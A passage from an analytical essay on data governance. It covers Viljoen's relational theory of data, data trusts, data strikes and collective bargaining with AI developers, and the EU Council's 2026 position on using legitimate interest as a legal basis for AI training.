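This does no harm overall if *v* is 1 or less, because the information is worth at least as much to the platform as privacy is to the users, although the platform keeps nearly all the gain. If *v* is 5 and the correlation is almost perfect, the platform gains 2, the users together lose 5.5, and the platform pays them almost nothing. Banning the sale would then make the three of them better off in total. The price of data may therefore be low only because other people have already given most of the privacy away, so a low price does not support the inference some economists have drawn, that people care little about privacy.

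Acemoglu and colleagues also find that competition between platforms does not solve the problem and can make it worse. A tax set separately for each person would work in theory but is impractical. They propose that an intermediary remove the part of each user's data that correlates with other people's data before the platform sees it. Unlike anonymisation, which hides the person who shares the data, this procedure would hide everyone else. If Viljoen is right about where the value of data lies, companies would resist it because it removes much of what they are paying for.

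Other people's data can also help a consumer. *The Economics of Social Data* (2020) models consumers who each have an imperfect signal about their own preferences. If the signals share a common error, a consumer can use other people's signals to filter it out, so she benefits when they share. If she learns nothing from their signals, their sharing only helps the producer learn about her, and she is worse off. Horizontal relations can therefore help or harm people, depending on the data and how someone uses it, which is why Viljoen does not propose preventing them altogether.

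These models measure privacy and money, and neither would capture the danger to Cara. Viljoen says that even if the profits were divided equally, the uses of data that help one group dominate another would remain. A lawful market may even protect such uses. US immigration authorities might have needed a warrant to get location records directly from phone carriers or app companies, but they bought access commercially from Venntel, which makes a constitutional challenge harder to win.

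### Stronger personal rights

Other reformers, whom Viljoen calls "dignitarian", reject selling data. They see data about a person as an extension of that person, and they want rights over it that nobody can sign away. Shoshana Zuboff's attack on companies that profit from people's inner lives belongs to this tradition, as does much of the GDPR. Viljoen considers these reforms stronger than payment. They would let Adam refuse collection, or object when the police use his picture against him. But they would not stop the police from using it against Ben. Viljoen finds it "arbitrary and nonsensical" to protect Adam and not Ben, since both have the same interest in not being detained because of that tattoo.

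The same problem arises for a woman Viljoen calls Amy, who is in the first three months of pregnancy and wants to keep it private. Her employer might buy the information from her fertility app, or it might hire a firm that compares her with women known to be pregnant and reports a 95% chance that she is pregnant too. The intrusion is the same, but a right over the data she gave her app doesn't protect her in the second case.

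A defender of personal rights could answer that the law should protect Ben and Amy when someone uses a prediction on them. The GDPR already includes rights concerning profiling and automated decisions, and it places duties on companies that apply regardless of what individuals choose. Viljoen acknowledges both. This is a good reply to her claim that the law ignores people like Ben, because police who scan his tattoo are processing information about him, and he could have a right to challenge the result. But he would have that right only after the company had built the software and the police had stopped him, and every other person with the tattoo would have to bring a separate challenge. None of them would have had a say in whether the company should build the software.

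### Watercorp and Waterorg

Viljoen instead proposes judging the use of data by the relations it creates between people. In her view, a use is wrong when it exploits people or helps to oppress a group, and the people it affects should have a say in its purposes and conditions. She calls this treating data as a "democratic medium", and illustrates it with an example of two organisations that collect exactly the same data.

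Watercorp and Waterorg both record every time a household runs a tap, fills a kettle or waters its herbs, building a detailed picture of daily life. Watercorp, a company, might use the records to raise prices at peak hours, steer people towards a client's bottled drinks, or sell what it learns to insurers and employers. Waterorg, the public water authority of a drought-prone town, wants to reduce consumption and share water fairly as supplies shrink. The town's poorest districts, where more minority residents live, face the greatest risk of shortages.

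An approach based on individual rights would ask whether each household had consented to the data collection or received payment for it. It would ask this about both Waterorg and Watercorp, so it could not explain why many people would find one acceptable and the other not. A right to refuse would also do little for the residents who object to Waterorg's monitoring. Viljoen imagines a resident called Cate, who fears that the authority will use the data to restrict her water. If she withholds her records, Waterorg can estimate her consumption from similar households nearby. To protect herself, she needs a say in how the authority uses everyone's data.

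But if many households refuse, the authority may plan badly, and the driest districts will suffer most. Viljoen therefore concludes that Waterorg may make collection compulsory, provided that its institutions fully recognize the people affected, including those who object. Watercorp could not claim the same right even with better consent, because households have no power over its purposes.

The two halves of this argument are in some tension, because if Waterorg can learn about Cate from other households, it is unclear why it needs to compel her. The reason may be that people who refuse differ from everyone else. If heavy users refuse more often, or if residents of poor districts refuse because they distrust officials, a voluntary sample will mislead Waterorg about the people it most needs to understand. That justifies compelling a random sample, but not necessarily every household. Waterorg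 would need a further reason to monitor them all, such as rationing water house by house.

Viljoen argues that individuals should still be able to prevent anyone from singling them out or re-identifying them in data meant to describe a population, and should have rights over unique biometric identifiers used to recognise them. Those rights could stop software from recognising Adam by his tattoo, but they would not obviously stop it from classing Ben as a gang member.

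Viljoen also accepts that people have an interest in dignity, but one person's interests can conflict with another's. Amy may want strict limits on collecting data about early pregnancy, while another woman wants to share hers with an app. Someone has to weigh these interests for everyone, and Viljoen thinks the history of the group matters. Data about early pregnancy needs more care than data about "redheads who like cats", because pregnancy has long been a ground for controlling women, and red-haired cat lovers have no history of oppression as a class.

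### Who counts as the public

Reviewers have welcomed the theory. In Jotwell, a journal where legal scholars recommend new work, Ari Waldman wrote of a draft that Viljoen "could not be more right" about the mismatch between privacy laws and the data industry. A later article on Transformative Private Law describes her theory as one of the most important attempts to apply ideas of equality between people to data law. There are harder questions about what "democratic" means.

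A majority can vote to monitor a minority. The agencies in Viljoen's examples, the FBI and the immigration service, answer to an elected government, and that did not prevent the uses of data she condemns. She notes that private companies often supply the technology, but the agencies chose to buy it. Viljoen would reply that she does not equate democracy with majority rule. Following the philosophers Iris Marion Young and Elizabeth Anderson, she understands democracy as a condition in which people relate as equals, the opposite of domination. On that definition, a vote to track gang tattoos could be undemocratic however many people supported it.

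This keeps the theory from permitting majority tyranny, but the theory now relies mostly on the principle of equality, and citizens may disagree about what equality requires. A court could set limits, as constitutional rights do for Waterorg in her example, but a court that overrules voters is protecting people from the democratic process. Viljoen writes that one question her approach raises is how to balance fair recognition for everyone with special concern for minorities, but she doesn't say how an institution should do this.

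The institutions she mentions also differ widely, and include census bureaus, libraries and groups of workers who gather data about their employers. Public statistical agencies come closest to what Waterorg needs, because they already combine compulsory collection with strict limits on use and strong confidentiality. It is less clear how the census could be a model for governing a commercial AI system that its owner keeps adapting to new purposes. *An Argument For Positive Political Theories of Data Governance* (2022), Viljoen's follow-up essay, discusses demands the public might make on privately held data, in addition to protections against collection.

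Deciding who should have a say is even harder when data crosses borders. The people who supply Waterorg's data and the people affected by its plans live in the same town and can vote there. An AI developer may train a model on text from a hundred countries and sell it in others, so that Pcollect and Puse share no government. Handing the decision to international bodies would not by itself solve this. *Data Injustice in Global Justice* (Lubin and Tang, 2025) criticises the unchecked collection of data by international courts and humanitarian organisations. These bodies serve public purposes, as Waterorg does, but the people whose data they hold cannot vote them out.

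## Data trusts, collective bargaining and the law on AI training (2018 to 2026)

Viljoen wants the people affected by data to have a say in its use, and they would need an institution to do so. *Bottom-up data Trusts* (Delacroix and Lawrence, 2019) proposed one based on the law of trusts. Other writers want unions that bargain over data. EU governments want to let companies develop AI without asking for consent, which would affect what trustees or unions could achieve.

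### Pooling rights in a trust

In a trust, one person, the trustee, holds something valuable and must manage it for the benefit of others. Delacroix, a legal scholar, and Lawrence, a machine-learning researcher, want trustees to hold people's rights over their data. Under the GDPR, a person can ask a company for a copy of her data, move it elsewhere and, in some circumstances, have it erased. Few people have the time to use these rights, and one person using them has little effect. Delacroix and Lawrence compare data trusts to the land societies of the nineteenth century, which helped people without property acquire the freehold land they needed to vote.

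Suppose 40,000 people with diabetes join a trust whose terms allow medical research and forbid sales to insurers. A developer wants to train a model on their glucose readings. The trustees could agree on condition that the developer reports how it uses the readings and does not give insurers access to the model. If the developer broke these conditions, the trustees could demand that it erase all 40,000 records, which gives them leverage that a single patient would lack.

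The trustees owe the members undivided loyalty, which is stricter than an ordinary duty of care, where reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm are enough. They may draw a salary but may not otherwise profit from the trust, and if a member sues, they have to prove that they acted in the members' interests. Delacroix and Lawrence reject the legal scholar Jack Balkin's proposal to make the companies that collect data "information fiduciaries", because a company also has to make money for its shareholders from the same data. Its loyalty would be divided, like that of a doctor who earns a commission on the drugs she prescribes.

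Delacroix and Lawrence want many trusts to exist, so that people can choose one that suits them and leave if they change their minds. One trust might give data freely to researchers, while another might seek the highest price or the lowest risk. Some would consult their members constantly, as a cooperative does. A member would have to judge only her own trust rather than every company, which would greatly reduce the problem of scale that Solove identified in privacy self-management.

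Letting people choose between trusts could, however, lead the trusts to undersell each other. If two trusts represent similar people, a developer that buys data from one also learns about the members of the other. By the reasoning of Acemoglu and colleagues, the second trust then has less to protect and will accept a lower price.

The design also depends on the right to erasure, because trustees who cannot withdraw data have little bargaining power. Delacroix and Lawrence acknowledge that the GDPR grants this right only in certain circumstances. A company can refuse, for example, if it has an overriding legitimate interest in continuing to use the data.

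Viljoen objects that pooling data subjects' rights in a trust still leaves out the people on whom companies use the data. The diabetes trust might license its readings for a model that employers later use to screen job applicants through their smartwatches. The applicants never joined the trust, and the trustees owe them nothing. The trust gives its members more power in their vertical relation with the developer but doesn't change their horizontal relation with the applicants.

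The trust's terms could forbid such screening, and members who cared about the applicants might choose a trust with those terms, but the applicants couldn't enforce them. Undivided loyalty to members could even work against the applicants, since trustees who turned down a lucrative offer to protect strangers might be failing their own members, unless the terms required them to refuse. Delacroix and Lawrence expect legislation to limit what trusts may choose, and suggest that it might require every trust to share some kinds of health data. A law could also ban the screening of job applicants, but their protection would then come from the law rather than the trust.

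### What happened to the early data trusts

In 2019 the Open Data Institute, a British non-profit, completed the first large test of data trusts, three government-funded pilots on city data in the London borough of Greenwich, the illegal wildlife trade and food waste. Each was mainly about how organisations could share data with one another. Delacroix and Lawrence think such arrangements are useful but doubt that they have much in common with legal trusts, in which people pool rights against the organisations that hold their data.

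Lawyers commissioned to advise on the pilots concluded that trust law was unsuitable, partly because it is doubtful whether data is property. Delacroix and Lawrence reply that the property question does not matter, because the trustees would hold the rights that laws such as the GDPR confer. If they are right, a trust's powers are limited to what those rights allow and will shrink whenever a legislature narrows them.

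In 2018, Sidewalk Labs, a sister company of Google, proposed that an independent trust govern the data from a sensor-filled district it was planning on Toronto's waterfront. The privacy expert Ann Cavoukian resigned as an adviser that October, after learning that the trust could not force other companies to remove identifying details when they collected data. The public agency in charge of the waterfront had the trust removed from the plan in 2019, and Sidewalk Labs abandoned the project in May 2020, citing economic uncertainty.

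The Toronto trust therefore never operated. It would have covered everyone who walked past a sensor, including people who had signed nothing, so in one respect it came closer to meeting Viljoen's concerns than a trust that people join. However, the people of Toronto had not pooled any rights in it or chosen its trustees, and the company that wanted the data had drafted the rules.

Aapti Institute and the Open Data Institute's *Enabling data sharing for social benefit through data trusts* (2021) includes a survey of 45 people who ran data trusts and similar projects or worked on related topics. The report found that existing projects performed many of the functions of a data trust, but that combining pooled rights, collective negotiation and independent trustees with fiduciary duties "remains a challenge". One of the three projects it examined in detail was Driver's Seat, a cooperative owned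 by drivers, which used their data to help them improve their performance. This kind of project can benefit its members without negotiating with an AI developer. In 2025, advocates of bargaining over data were still calling for new intermediaries to represent people, so the full design remained largely a proposal.

### Data as labour and the data strike

A union's power comes from its members' ability to stop work, rather than from legal rights as a trust's does. *Should We Treat Data as Labor?* (2018), by the economist Imanol Arrieta-Ibarra and four co-authors, including Jaron Lanier and Glen Weyl, argued that people who produce data are doing work. Technology companies treat data as a by-product of people's leisure and as the property of whoever collects it. If producing data is work, people can expect to be paid for it, but one person's data is worth little, so they would have to organise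 to bargain.

In a data strike, many people agree to withhold or delete their data at once, as striking workers withhold their labour. They can keep using a service while blocking its tracking, or leave it altogether. In 2019, Nicholas Vincent, Brent Hecht and Shilad Sen simulated such strikes against systems that recommend films. They removed some users' ratings from a public dataset, retrained the systems and measured how much worse the recommendations became. They concluded that data strikes could be effective, though organisers would face difficult trade-offs.

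Vincent and Hecht simulated a different tactic in 2021, in which users give their data to a smaller competitor of the company they want to pressure. In some cases, data from just 20% of users brought the competitor 80% of the way to the larger company's best performance. This is encouraging for users who can switch, but it also suggests that in those cases a company could lose most of its data to a strike and still keep most of its performance. A strike should do more damage when the strikers hold data the company cannot get elsewhere, such as records of a rare disease or reports of that morning's news.

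### The 2025 proposal for collective bargaining

*Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (Vincent, Prewitt and Li, 2025) focuses on the people who produce information. Its argument begins with an old problem in economics. Because anyone can copy information at almost no cost, competition pushes its price towards zero, and whoever paid to produce it may earn nothing back. Copyright, secrecy and the difficulty of extracting insights from large amounts of text have kept the price up, but AI removes much of that difficulty. Vincent and colleagues expect the gains to go to companies with enough capital to exploit what everyone can read, and they think journalists, researchers and volunteers will publish less as a result. This is a forecast, and they offer no measurements of it.

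They propose that large groups of producers appoint representatives to negotiate with AI companies. The agreements could restrict what a company does with a model, require it to report how it uses the data and provide for future payment. Information today is either private or open to everyone. They want a third option, in which representatives hold the information and release it under set conditions. These representatives could resemble Delacroix and Lawrence's trustees. A group could also license its work freely to everyone except the largest companies.

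Vincent and colleagues consider perhaps the most basic obstacle to be competition law, which generally forbids sellers to agree on prices. In the United States, unions of employees are exempt, but a group of freelance writers or website owners that refused to license below a certain price could look like a cartel. Vincent and colleagues therefore ask the competition authorities for a "safe harbor", a rule that such groups do not break the law. In a footnote, they admit that organised producers could become an unhealthy cartel, but they don't say how a regulator should tell when this has happened.

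A group also needs to know what its data is worth to a model, which researchers can so far only estimate. It needs systems to store the data and trace where it goes, and it has to persuade people to join. The proposal would build on existing organisations in fields such as medicine and journalism, since people in these fields already have interests in common.

AI companies may not need a deal if they can get the same information elsewhere. Some have trained on scraped and pirated works, and some train on the output of other companies' models. A newspaper that withholds its articles gains little if many other websites copy them. If one developer pays for the articles, a rival may still learn much of their content from that developer's model. Vincent and colleagues urge producers to publish in ways that block this "backdoor access", but barriers to scrapers may also inconvenience readers, and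 producers cannot withdraw what companies have already copied.

Viljoen's objection to data trusts applies here too, because the negotiators represent only the people who supply data. The proposal lets negotiators restrict later uses of the data, so a nurses' union could insist that no one use its members' notes to deny patients treatment. But patients would then depend on the nurses' goodwill, and on the nurses not trading the restriction away for more money.

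### What the Hollywood unions won in 2023

Unions have already bargained over AI, most visibly in American film and television. The Writers Guild of America went on strike for 148 days in 2023. Under the resulting contract, studios may not count AI output as a writer's literary material or require writers to use AI, and they must tell writers if any material they give them is AI-generated. The two sides did not settle whether anyone may train AI on writers' scripts, but the guild reserved the right to argue that the contract or the law forbids it.

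The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, went further on digital replicas. Its 2023 contract requires a studio to get an actor's consent before creating or using a replica of her, and to describe the intended use reasonably specifically. The union negotiated minimum terms for everyone, and each actor can accept or refuse a replica under those terms. This resembles the two-stage process that O'Neill suggested for genetic databases, and it avoids many of the problems with tick-box consent, because an actor doesn't have to negotiate the basic terms alone with a studio.

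Both unions won these terms by withholding labour. Studios needed new scripts and performances and could not get them elsewhere at the same quality. The writers had much less control over training data, because studios usually own the scripts they commission, and the contract does not bind an AI developer that copied those scripts from another source. Most people who supply training data don't have an employer who depends on their work, so the Hollywood contracts are a poor guide to what users of a chatbot or a forum could win.

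### Legitimate interest and the EU Council's position

People who cannot strike depend more on the law. Under the GDPR, a company can rely on legitimate interest instead of consent if its aim is lawful and genuine, the processing is necessary for that aim, and the data subject's rights and interests do not outweigh it. For example, a developer might want to train on posts from an old health forum. Building a useful model is a legitimate aim, but the developer would also have to show that posts without names or symptoms would not be enough, and consider whether the people who wrote the posts could reasonably expect this use. The developer makes this assessment itself, although a regulator or court can later disagree.

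In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. It would add an Article 88c to the GDPR stating that companies can rely on legitimate interest to develop and operate AI. Member states at first explicitly opposed the article in their compromise text of 15 April 2026, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*.

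Industry groups wanted it back. The *Joint Industry Letter Digital Omnibus* (2026) complained in September that the latest draft mentioned legitimate interest only in a recital (an explanatory passage in the law's preamble), and that this would leave businesses uncertain and let countries interpret the rule differently. The think tank CERRE had similarly argued in *Making Data Protection Fit for the Age of AI* (2026) that legal uncertainty had held back European AI development.

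The Irish government, which was chairing the negotiations, restored the article as Article 88bis. The Council of the EU announced the member states' agreed position on 21 October in *Digital rulebook* (2026). White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* quotes the Irish minister Thomas Byrne as saying that the package would "reduce compliance costs and boost competitiveness and innovation".

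*Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes the text in detail. AI companies already often rely on legitimate interest, but its use for training is legally contested. Article 88bis would confirm that they may use it for this purpose. They would still have to weigh their interest against the data subject's, and data subjects would have the right to object under Article 21 of the GDPR. Sensitive data, such as health records, could appear in training data only incidentally, and a company that found any would have to delete it. If deletion were technically impossible, the company would have to keep the data out of the model's output and away from third parties.

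The privacy campaign group noyb published its response, *AI* (2026), two days after the vote. Its founder, Max Schrems, called the change "a digital expropriation of Europeans". The group says the article would treat using personal data for AI as automatically lawful, even for people who have never been customers of an AI company and for messages they wrote decades ago. It calls the safeguards empty because they restate duties that already apply. It expects the benefits to go mostly to large American companies, since few European ones have as much data or capital.

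"Automatically lawful" seems too strong, because Article 88bis relies on the existing ground of legitimate interest and so keeps the balancing test. ETUCE, a federation of European teachers' unions, made a narrower and more convincing version of the criticism in *Students are not for Data Mining* (2026). It warned that naming AI in the law could create a presumption that AI has great social value, which would tilt the balance against students and staff. ETUCE was criticising a September draft that had dropped the right to object. The Council later restored a right to object, but this does not remove the presumption.

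noyb is largely right about the safeguards. The right to object under Article 21 already applies whenever a company relies on legitimate interest. Cornelißen reads the new text as extending that right to AI processing on any legal ground. This would add some protection, but not for the training that Article 88bis is mainly about. The limits on sensitive data are more substantial, though they come with a new exception that lets some of this data stay in training sets.

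The governments disagreed. *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Stroebele Romero, 2026) reports that, before the vote, Spain wanted companies to keep having to justify their use of real data, and Bulgaria, Latvia and Estonia objected to singling out one technology in the GDPR. Germany pressed for looser rules in general. noyb lists Germany among the position's supporters, but *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that Germany voted against it, along with Austria and Estonia. Even if Rudl is right, Germany was not defending consent, since its reported complaints concerned matters such as trade secrets and the lack of an impact assessment.

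The Council's position is not yet law. The European Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027, after which the two institutions will negotiate with the Commission. Of the two members leading Parliament's work, Marina Kaljurand, a social democrat, rules out compromises on data protection, while Aura Salla, a conservative, wants "a real deregulation agenda". By early October they had more than 1,500 amendments to consider. On 19 November, a coalition including the French human rights association LDH urged legislators in *Un an plus tard, une large coalition lance un appel aux législateurs* (2026) not to sacrifice citizens' rights for the sake of simplification.

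### Whether anyone gains a collective say

Viljoen also accepts that an institution may sometimes use people's data without their individual consent, as Waterorg does. Elected governments agreed on Article 88bis, and Parliament has to approve any final version, so the rule will have some democratic authority. But Waterorg's residents keep a say over what it does with their data. Under Article 88bis, each company would choose its own purposes and do its own balancing test, and the people affected would have no part in either decision.

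The balancing test also leaves out some of the people Viljoen is concerned about. The GDPR lets a company count the interests of third parties, such as patients whom a medical model might help, in favour of processing. Against processing, it mentions only the data subject's interests and rights. When a company trains a model on Adam's data, harm to Ben has no obvious place in the test, although Ben gains rights once someone processes data about him.

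Other parts of the package could weaken existing and proposed collective institutions. Under the Council's text, pseudonymised data, in which codes replace names, would not count as personal data for a recipient who cannot identify anyone from it. A data trust could then have no GDPR rights to exercise against a developer that bought such data. The Council's text would also make it easier for companies to refuse unfounded or excessive requests for access to data. Uber drivers have used access requests to defend their rights at work. *Digitaler Omnibus*, a collection of reports by the German news site netzpolitik.org, includes a European Trade Union Institute study that found the Commission's original proposal would weaken workers' data rights.

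The right to object could still become a collective tool, depending on its wording. The Commission's draft Article 88c gave people an unconditional right to object. A union could have asked a million members to use it on the same day, and companies would have had to stop using any of the members' data for AI, in effect a data strike backed by law. Under Article 21, however, each member has to give grounds relating to her particular situation, and the company can refuse if it shows compelling reasons to continue. A million members who object for the same reason would find it hard to show that the reason relates to each member's particular situation.
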